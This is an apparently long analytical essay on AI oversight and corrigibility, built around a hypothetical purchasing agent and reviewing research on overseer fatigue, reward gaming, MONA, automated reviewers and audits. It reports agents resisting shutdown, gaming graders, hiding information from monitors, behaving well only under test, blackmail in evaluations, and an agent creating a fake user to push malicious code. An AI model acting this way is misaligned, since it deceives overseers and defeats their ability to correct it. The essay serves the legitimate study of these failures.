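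They also reject penalties for deception, because an agent that gains by misleading its programmers will still gain by influencing them in ways the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

The robot in the off-switch game defers to people because it is unsure what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argues that this reason disappears as the agent learns. Imagine an agent that considers three goals equally likely and believes that people know which one is right. If it acts on a guess, it scores 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise, or 0.33 on average. If it lets people do the job, it scores 0.7, because they are less capable. If it watches people until it knows the goal and then acts alone, it scores nearly 1. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off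 while it is learning, and once it has learned everything it can from people, it has no reason to defer to them.

This would be harmless if the agent had learned the right goal. The danger is that a faulty learning method will make the agent confident in a wrong one. The agent would then have the same reason to resist repairs to the method as to resist a change of goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is unsure only about people's favourite colour and intends to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour. No amount of evidence about colours would change its plan to make paperclips. Carey's faulty agent ignored shutdown orders for much the same reason.

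Both sides could be right about the agents they describe. Soares and Yudkowsky describe an agent that pursues some result in the world, so a correction matters to it only if the correction changes that result. Christiano describes an agent with no such result to protect. The dispute is over which kind of agent training produces, and whether an agent that predicts its overseer's wishes well in ordinary cases will still do so in unusual ones.

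An agent's behaviour alone may not reveal its motives for a long time. A purchasing agent might report its mistakes because the manager wants to know about them, or because honest reports have so far earned approval. The two agents would act alike until a report was likely to bring disapproval. Cursor's Composer asked clarifying questions that looked like deference but were partly a way of avoiding penalties, which gives some reason for caution. An agent also seems closer to the one Soares and Yudkowsky fear if it plans over a long task and loses reward whenever somebody denies a request.

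### A loop that runs through the overseer

These arguments treat the overseers as fixed, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents changes the overseers too. Long use of AI weakens the attention and skill that good supervision needs, so overseers approve more readily. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training favours outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries and plans simple enough to skim. Overseers use even less attention and skill to review such outputs, so both weaken further and the cycle repeats.

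This loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential", and no study has followed it through a full cycle. But several of its links can be checked separately.

Attention seems to fall during long sessions. In the test with dangerous commands, the share of testers who caught one dropped from about 17% to about 5%. This could greatly affect what an agent learns. With a reward of +1 for an approved request and −1 for a denied one, and an overall denial rate of 3%, a safe request earns on average 0.28 more than a dangerous one at the higher catch rate. At the lower rate the difference is only 0.04, so approvals collected late in such a session would give an agent almost no reason to prefer the safe request.

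It is less clear whether approvals from tired users reach training. Cursor and OpenAI have trained models on users' reactions, but neither has published how much of that feedback came from people who had stopped paying attention. Developers are also using more AI-generated feedback. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep models aligned, but it should also weaken the loop they describe. If human feedback counts for less in training, careless approvals do less harm, though the benefit of careful denials shrinks too.

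There is better evidence that training exploits weak judgement where it already exists. Meta's chatbot collected more hearts while becoming less helpful, and Wen and colleagues found that readers accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, though the reading task was nearly impossible to solve honestly. Neither study tested whether people who spend months with easily approved outputs become worse judges, which would have to happen for training and weak judgement to keep making each other worse.

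Outputs that are easy to read can improve supervision. Hossain and colleagues found this with one-sentence summaries, but those summaries linked to the evidence, and nobody had trained their wording to win approval. If a purchasing agent learned to write "routine order, all checks complete", its summaries would be just as quick to read but far less useful.

Errors can stabilize even in a closed loop. If the errors in one round weaken supervision enough to raise an agent's $k$ from 0.5 to 0.8, then with $b = 0.1$ its error would settle at 0.5 instead of 0.2, which is worse but stable. The loop is most dangerous where corrections were already working poorly, because the same increase of 0.3 would take an agent with a $k$ of 0.8 to 1.1, and its error would grow without limit.

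### Evidence that people lose skill

An overseer's loss of skill carries over into the next round, unlike tiredness, which passes overnight. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the rare times they have to take over.

The most quoted measurement for AI comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The study looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

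The drop is more striking because more of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the rate should have risen slightly. Other differences between the two groups of patients could have lowered it. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest change.

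A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no such decline. It followed examinations at a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with the software installed in half of the examination units, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept up a high detection rate without the software, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and notes that seasonal variation or a changed mix of patients could explain that study's result.

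In both studies the centres still did some examinations without the software, so neither study shows what happens when people stop doing the work altogether. That case is more relevant to agents, because an office manager who only approves purchases may not have compared suppliers or read a contract for years. Colonoscopy also differs from approving an agent's plan because the doctor still does the examination.

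Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing unlike groups, but those run so far cover very short periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with a final sample of 585, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked without it. Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, close to the unaided group. But people chose how to use the assistant, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

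People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so this looks more like a loss of effort than of skill. The participants' pay did not depend on getting the answers right, which made giving up easy. The assistant also had the correct solutions, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice its mistakes. Still, a loss of effort would be enough for the first step of the proposed loop, because an overseer who is used to good answers may stop checking even when still able to.

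### Whose intent counts after it has changed

The formula measures error against the overseers' intent, which an agent can also change. If working with the purchasing agent for a year convinces the manager that vetting suppliers is a waste of time, the gap between the agent's behaviour and the manager's wishes shrinks even though the agent has not improved. The error may have grown relative to what the manager wanted in January.

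*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes this problem by letting a person's reward function change in response to what the AI does, whereas standard models of reinforcement learning use one reward function throughout. In its main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Over five steps, a system judged by Bob's views at each moment does best by converting him, for a total of 300, whatever he thought at the outset.

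Judging the system by Bob's original views would prevent this. But if Bob already believed in the conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep feeding them to him, even if he might otherwise have come to doubt them. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". A firm that permanently held its agent to what the manager wanted in January would have a similar problem if those wishes were mistaken.

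The numbers alone are not enough to determine which standard is right. The same ratings could come from someone who hates the first week of exercise and later values it, and most people would welcome that influence. Whether the influence is welcome depends on how the change came about. The manager may have seen accurate records showing that vetting had caught no fraud in five years, or may have grown tired of requests that the agent had learned to make tedious. An observer who knew only the manager's January and December ratings could not tell which had happened.

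Work for an organisation is somewhat easier to judge than Bob's case. The 500-euro rule protects the firm's money, and the manager's change of heart does not by itself change that purpose. A finance director who has never used the agent can still say what the rule was for. But this check depends on the quality of the director's information, so it is weaker if the reports on suppliers also come from the agent.

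The paper is pessimistic about finding a single correct standard but less so about practice. People help friends whose preferences change, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of whose wishes should take priority. If Alice asks an assistant in January to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then asks it in June to order her a burger, the assistant could make the wrong choice, but so could a thoughtful friend.

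### Longer tasks and gamed grading

Agents now do much more between one correction and the next. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. An overseer who reviews the result of a 27-hour task in half an hour spends less than 2% of the time a skilled person would need to do it.

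Longer tasks affect both $b$ and $k$. They leave room for more new errors in each round, which raises $b$. If the overseer sees only the final result, they are also more likely to miss a mistake made partway through, which raises $k$. At a success rate of one half, somebody has to catch the failures, and an overseer who could not have done the task may struggle to recognise them. But more capable agents should make fewer mistakes on tasks of any given length, so the total error need not rise. The risk is greatest if firms respond to better agents by giving them longer tasks without adding supervision.

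Christiano is now much more pessimistic than the 2017 argument might suggest. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the warning behind this statement, that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

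Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the project's maintainer objected, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable. The maintainer had no authority over the agent, so the objection was not a correction. But the agent treated a person's refusal as an obstacle to get around, which is the opposite of what the 2017 argument requires.

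That argument concerned agents that developers could build, so the warning does not refute it. The forecast of takeover is also one expert's judgement, not a measurement of $k$. In an interview a few days later, summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected fixing flawed rewards and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, Christiano gave no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control systems far more capable than themselves.

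Gaming also makes it harder to tell whether errors are shrinking or growing. In another of the lectures, reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that models can detect when people are testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. If a purchasing agent behaved well whenever it detected an audit, the firm would record fewer errors after each round of corrections and conclude that $k$ was well below 1, regardless of what the agent did with unaudited payments.

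## Ways to keep learned constraints tied to the overseers' intent

A "Deny" button records only that the office manager refused a payment. Pressing it could also prompt the manager to say what was wrong and whether the refusal covers this payment, this supplier or every large first payment. For the 740-euro denial, ticking "this supplier" would settle in one click what would otherwise take three more decisions. Approvals should prompt for the same information.

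Mitchell and colleagues list similar aids in an inventory drawn from research on automation. For example, reviewers could record their own view before seeing what the agent recommends, or state the assumption behind an approval. Mitchell and colleagues did not test these proposals on people supervising agents. A manager who clicks through fifty prompts without reading them may also type "ok" as the reason each time. Software could limit this by asking for a reason only when the possible readings would lead to different decisions about payments the agent is likely to face.

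Reviewing plans instead of single steps also cuts the number of questions, and Claude Code's users push back on plans far more often than on permission prompts. For the purchasing agent, a plan might be a weekly list of orders. The manager would then see two 400-euro payments to the same new supplier side by side, neither of which the 500-euro rule would have flagged. But an agent may not do what it planned, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent's plan accurately reflected its actions. The firm's software would have to compare each payment with the approved list and stop the agent when they differ.

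### Planted errors and rotation

The firm can test whether the manager is paying attention by planting an error. It puts an invoice with forged bank details in the queue, blocks the payment whatever the manager clicks, and records the click. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors should trigger a break, a change of task or more training. Weber and Taneja recommend similar checks for their agent, whose autonomy depends on a low correction rate.

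Planted errors could also improve what the agent learns. Methods that weight reviewers by reliability have to estimate it from the reviewers' own labels, but the firm knows the right answer for each planted invoice and can measure reliability directly. It could then discard approvals from periods when the manager was missing the planted invoices. Twenty planted errors, with a pass mark of 13, would be enough to separate a good reviewer from a poor one. A manager who catches 80% of such errors would fail about 3% of the time, and one who catches 40% would pass about 2% of the time.

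The firm must keep planted invoices out of the training data, or it will penalise the agent for requests the agent never made. The test covers only faults that somebody thought to plant. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. If the results affect the manager's pay, the manager may start refusing anything unusual.

Rotating reviewers should reduce fatigue, and periodically doing the purchasing by hand should help people keep their skills. The benefit of rotation alone is limited, however. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so even reviewers who never tired might miss five out of six. Rotation also would not remove a bias that all the reviewers share.

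### Rules that a person must approve

Even careful reviewers may lack the authority to change a limit, so the firm can use their corrections to propose rules but not to put them into force.

*Organizational Control Layer* tests part of this idea on an AI seller that negotiates with buyers, some of whom try to trick it. When the seller violates its policy, a language model drafts a rule to prevent a repeat. The system then runs six test negotiations, three hostile and three harmless, with and without the draft. The rule passes only if it stops at least one proposal, no violation gets through, and it blocks no additional safe steps. It must also either block more violations or not reduce the number of successful tasks. Another automated check looks for duplicate and unsupported rules. Learned rules can add restrictions but cannot relax the ones people wrote.

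Only three of 26 candidate rules passed, all about privacy. The researchers then froze the rules and tested them on new buyers, with two different models as the seller.

| Rules in force | Qwen: hostile negotiations with a violation | Qwen: harmless negotiations wrongly blocked | Claude: hostile negotiations with a violation | Claude: harmless negotiations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 57.0% | 0% | 52.8% | 0% |
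| Plus the three that passed | 31.1% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Plus all 26 candidates | 28.9% | 13.3% | 30.6% | 16.7% |

The three rules gave about as much protection as all 26 and blocked no harmless negotiations. But the comparison doesn't prove that testing picked the better rules, since three rules have fewer chances to block anything than 26. With only three harmless tests, a rule that wrongly interferes with one harmless negotiation in ten would pass 73% of the time. The seller also had deliberately weak instructions, and a language model decided what counted as a violation.

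A smaller experiment in the same paper resembles the purchasing agent's job. The learned rule blocked an order if the same product was already on its way from the same supplier. The system placed a duplicate order in all 12 risky cases without the rule and in none with it. All 12 normal orders still went ahead with the rule in place.

No person reviewed these rules, so the results support testing rules but don't show whether human approval helps. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* gives people a much larger role. Its system learns outside the path that delivers work and produces only candidates, such as fixes and hints, which a person must approve before the system reuses or retires them. The design is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure whether the system learns anything useful, and only 17 of its 1,801 recorded checks came from production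 work.

One of its measurements is relevant to human approval. An automated adviser flagged 518 cases to block, but only two were actually blocked. People who had to read warnings like these would soon stop reading them. A firm should therefore test candidate rules before showing them to people, so that the finance director reads three rules instead of 26.

Overseers also need a way to withdraw rules they have approved. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) put the constraint in a separate evaluator that scores each action before it happens. Developers correct the evaluator with small numbered patches, check that each patch hasn't broken anything that worked, and can withdraw a patch without retraining the agent. In one demonstration, an evaluator wrongly rewarded 4,927 of the 8,000 points on a grid. After twelve rounds of patches, it made none of these errors and still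 accepted all 783 points it was supposed to accept. In another, a medical assistant referred nine of 15 cases for review at first and none after two patches.

Both demonstrations used the same cases to find faults and to test the repairs, so they show only that the mechanism runs, which is all Malomgré and Simoens claim. A referral rate of zero isn't clearly good either, because it leaves overseers with nothing to correct, much as the manager stopped seeing payments below the purchasing agent's moving limit.

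If learned rules can only tighten a constraint, the 500-euro limit cannot rise. It can still become a nuisance, because each bad payment adds a restriction and nothing removes one. Someone with the authority to loosen the limit has to review the rules from time to time.

### Training on approval of each step

Approving a rule does not change the agent's incentives. An agent that notices the 500-euro limit applies only to new suppliers could place a pointless 20-euro order with a new stationer to make the stationer an existing supplier, and then pay 740 euros without asking anyone.

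Ordinary reinforcement learning may teach this trick, because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In situation $s$, training favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training accounts for later steps only through this estimate.

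In this example, a completed payment earns +1, a denial earns −1, the manager approves 70% of requests, and the extra order subtracts 0.1. The last column gives hypothetical ratings of the first step by the manager.

| First step | Total reward in ordinary training | Reward for the first step in MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the 740-euro payment | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Place a pointless 20-euro order, then pay 740 euros | 0.9 | −0.1 |

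Ordinary training favours the trick, whereas MONA favours asking. This holds even if the manager doesn't know what the small order is for, because the order will still seem pointless.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs then passed. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on independent ones. In another setting, a simple simulated agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes.

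In the second setting, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision. After ordinary training, the model described identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, so its tone revealed the nationality. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model didn't signal nationality this way, and its score was about the best possible without knowing the nationality.

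The monitor seems to have contributed little to the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. The pressure came from the reward for correct loan decisions.

MONA can reduce performance because the agent learns only strategies whose steps look good to an overseer beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Losing such strategies seems acceptable for an agent that buys stationery. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so that advice may need revisiting.

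The approval must also be based on a prediction, not on observed results. When Farquhar and colleagues scored the rewritten loan applications by the decisions a fixed copy of the model made, the hidden signals reappeared. If a firm rated each step by whether the purchase eventually went through, it would be using ordinary training again.

In practice, a firm would probably train a model to predict the overseer's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the camera setting. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated but did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Most of the failures may reflect a lack of training, since that agent had 1,536 training steps and the original experiment used about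 a million. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that can hardly do anything has little opportunity to cheat.

MONA does not prevent tricks that work in a single step. If the agent describes its 20-euro order as "a sample, to check quality", the manager may rate that step highly. The agent can still gain as much from sycophancy and misleading requests as before. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to check, but this is true only if the overseer has enough information.

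### Fixing how often each action may happen

Another way to change the incentive comes from economics. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study a decision-maker who depends on reports from an expert with unknown preferences. In their example, a chief executive wants to shrink a company and asks the head of each division to rate its staff. Division heads care about the company but may also prefer a large or small team. The chief executive announces in advance that every division will lose 10% of its staff, so the ratings determine only who leaves.

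This is a *quota rule*, and a short calculation explains its effect. Let the expert's payoff from action $a$ in circumstances $\omega$ be

$$v(a,\omega) = u(a,\omega) + b(a)$$

where $u$ is the decision-maker's own payoff and $b$ is the expert's bias. The bias is constant in the sense that it depends on the action and not on the circumstances. If the quota fixes the share $q(a)$ of cases that get each action, the expert's average gain from bias is $\sum_a q(a)\,b(a)$. Nothing in the reports can change that sum, so the expert can gain only by improving $u$. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when the decision-maker knows neither the bias nor what information the expert could supply, some quota rule gives the best worst-case result.

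A purchasing agent rewarded for every approved payment has a bias of this kind. If the manager committed to approving exactly 90 of every 100 requests, the agent would collect 90 rewards however it worded its requests. But the quota would force the manager to refuse five sound requests when 95 of the 100 were sound, and to approve ten bad ones when only 80 were.

Quotas also don't prevent a bias towards particular cases, such as a preference for one stationer, because they set how many requests succeed but not which ones. Worse, this agent produces the requests itself, so it could add ten absurd ones to use up the refusals.

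A gentler version would apply the quota to checks. For every 100 payments, the manager must pick the five most doubtful and phone the suppliers. The agent's wording can influence which five the manager picks but can't reduce the number to zero, and even a manager inclined to approve everything still has to choose. A bad choice wastes only a phone call. The theorem doesn't cover this use, and nobody seems to have tested quotas on AI agents.

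### An automated reviewer

All the remedies so far depend on somebody reading carefully. Claude Code now depends less on this because an automated check decides which actions go ahead. In the experiment with dangerous commands, the check caught 89% of them, and this rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. In Anthropic's command-by-command comparison, the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. Adding a tester after the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

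Evidence from real work also favors the automated check, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A language model graded the harm. Users also chose which mode to work in, so some of the difference may reflect how cautious they were.

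Anthropic sets most of the criteria for this check. The check aims to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems, and it takes into account what the user asked for. A firm can add its own prohibitions. But nobody at Anthropic knows why the finance director set the limit at 500 euros, and a check for destructive actions would not necessarily stop two 400-euro payments. The firm itself would have to write the limit's purpose into the rules.

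Anthropic also does most of the correcting. For example, it changed the check to look for unsaved work before allowing a command that might discard it. When the check blocks something, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This is a reasonable safeguard against a faulty check, but it returns the decision to a person who is out of practice, just when the agent has repeatedly tried things the check classified as dangerous. The prompt should at least show what the check blocked and why.

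An automated reviewer can also change what an agent learns. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, 1% of them dangerous, about 47% of the reviewer's blocks would fall on dangerous requests if it wrongly blocked 1% of safe ones, compared with 4.5% of human denials. The 1% error rate is an assumption, because Anthropic's announcement gives no figure. At that rate, a block would be much stronger evidence that a request was dangerous than a human denial would be.

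It seems safer to use the check to stop actions and to keep its verdicts out of the agent's reward. If every violation had the same 89% chance of being caught, a penalty slightly larger than the gain from a violation would be enough to make compliance the better choice for the agent. But an automated check will tend to miss the same kinds of command every time, and training could push the agent towards those commands. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

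### Written principles alongside corrections

Automated reviewers and learning agents both need an explanation of what a constraint is for, and a firm can write one down. Anthropic does this for its models in a document it calls a constitution. In January 2026, it replaced a simple list of principles with a version meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*).

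The best evidence that giving reasons helps comes from *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. They then trained it in several ways.

| Training material | Rate of misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
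| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its values | About 3% |
| The same kind of examples, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone had little effect, although they closely resembled the test. When the researchers chose examples using the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF, the results were even worse. They suspect that this reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations, which is the problem with relying on labels alone.

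Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice were as effective with far less text. Having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution was crucial. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In a separate comparison, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

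These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. They also seem to carry over to new situations better than gains from training on the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, using material from Claude rather than corrections from overseers. The results also seem hard to reconcile with the experiment by Jose and Stastny, in which teaching a model a principle beforehand gave no protection once training rewarded it for cheating. Perhaps principles survive later training unless it rewards the model for violating them. If so, an agent given a written purpose for the 500-euro limit would not keep following it through a year of approvals that contradict it. Kutasov and colleagues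 also warn that a model may memorise a constitution without internalising it. Claude models still sometimes go badly wrong, as the fake user in the UK AI Security Institute's test showed.

A written purpose helps the firm even if the model doesn't follow it. Suppose the purchasing agent's rule reads, "This limit prevents losses on fraudulent or careless first orders. Ask about any payment that would defeat it." Software could then send the finance director every approval that appears to conflict with that purpose, before the agent learns from the approval. The director might decide to change the written purpose, but everyone could see the change.

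### A quarterly audit for the purchasing agent

The firm still needs to check whether any of these measures work, for example by revisiting the same set of past cases every quarter.

In January, before the agent starts learning, the firm picks 200 past payment requests. A panel of three people who don't use the agent judges them from bank records and supplier files, not from the agent's summaries. The panel decides that the agent should have paid in 100 cases and should have asked or refused in the other 100. The second group includes split payments, changed bank details and 15 first orders worth 510 to 700 euros. Nobody may use these cases for training.

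Each quarter, the firm runs the current agent on all 200 cases with payments disabled. The panel also judges the cases again, in a new order, without seeing its earlier answers or the agent's. This takes each person a little over two hours if they average about 39 seconds per case, the median when Hossain and colleagues showed reviewers the full log.

People don't always repeat their own judgements, so the panel does the exercise twice in January to measure how much its answers vary. It changes 12 answers, making six more lenient and six stricter. The agent pays in four of the 100 cases where it should have asked or refused. Before going further, the firm commits in writing to restoring the last version that passed if that number reaches 10. It also sets a threshold of 20 needless requests among the other 100 cases, because an agent that asks about everything would otherwise pass.

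| Audit | Wrong payments by the agent, out of 100 | Panel answers that became more lenient | Panel answers that became stricter | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 6 | 6 | Start |
| April | 5 | 7 | 5 | Continue |
| July | 12 | 6 | 7 | Restore the April version |
| October | 6 | 12 | 2 | Pause learning and ask the finance director |

In July the agent had changed but the panel's standard had not, so the firm restores the April version of the agent. It then adds the later corrections in small batches, testing the agent on other cases after each one, until it finds the batch that caused the problem.

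October needs a different response because the agent had hardly changed, but the panel had become more lenient. Random wavering would produce a split of 12 to 2 or more towards leniency less than 1% of the time. Weber and Taneja similarly distinguish between an agent that has got worse, an expert whose methods have changed and criteria that have shifted. Restoring an old agent would help only if the agent had got worse. The finance director has to find out whether the panel learned something about suppliers or just got used to the agent, then either confirm the old limit or change it in writing.

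If the agent and the panel had both become lenient, they would have agreed almost perfectly, and only the January answers would have shown that they had changed.

A threshold of 10 wrong payments is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and catching real increases in errors. If the cases are treated as a random sample, an agent that still makes the wrong payment 4% of the time would reach the threshold in fewer than 1% of audits. If its rate had risen to 15%, it would reach the threshold about 94% of the time. But if the rate had doubled to 8%, an audit would catch it only 28% of the time, so the firm might want more cases or a lower threshold. The moving limit would be easy to spot, because by the time it reached 732 euros, the agent would be paying all 15 of the first orders between 510 and 700 euros without asking.

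The fixed cases will go out of date as fraudsters change their methods, so the firm should build up a second set and keep the first for comparison. The panel's January answers may also have been wrong, in which case the audit checks whether the agent repeats the panel's mistakes. And an agent that recognises the test could behave well only while it is being tested. For these reasons, the firm also picks 20 completed payments at random each quarter and phones the suppliers, using numbers that did not come from the agent. If something is wrong with 5% of payments, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them.
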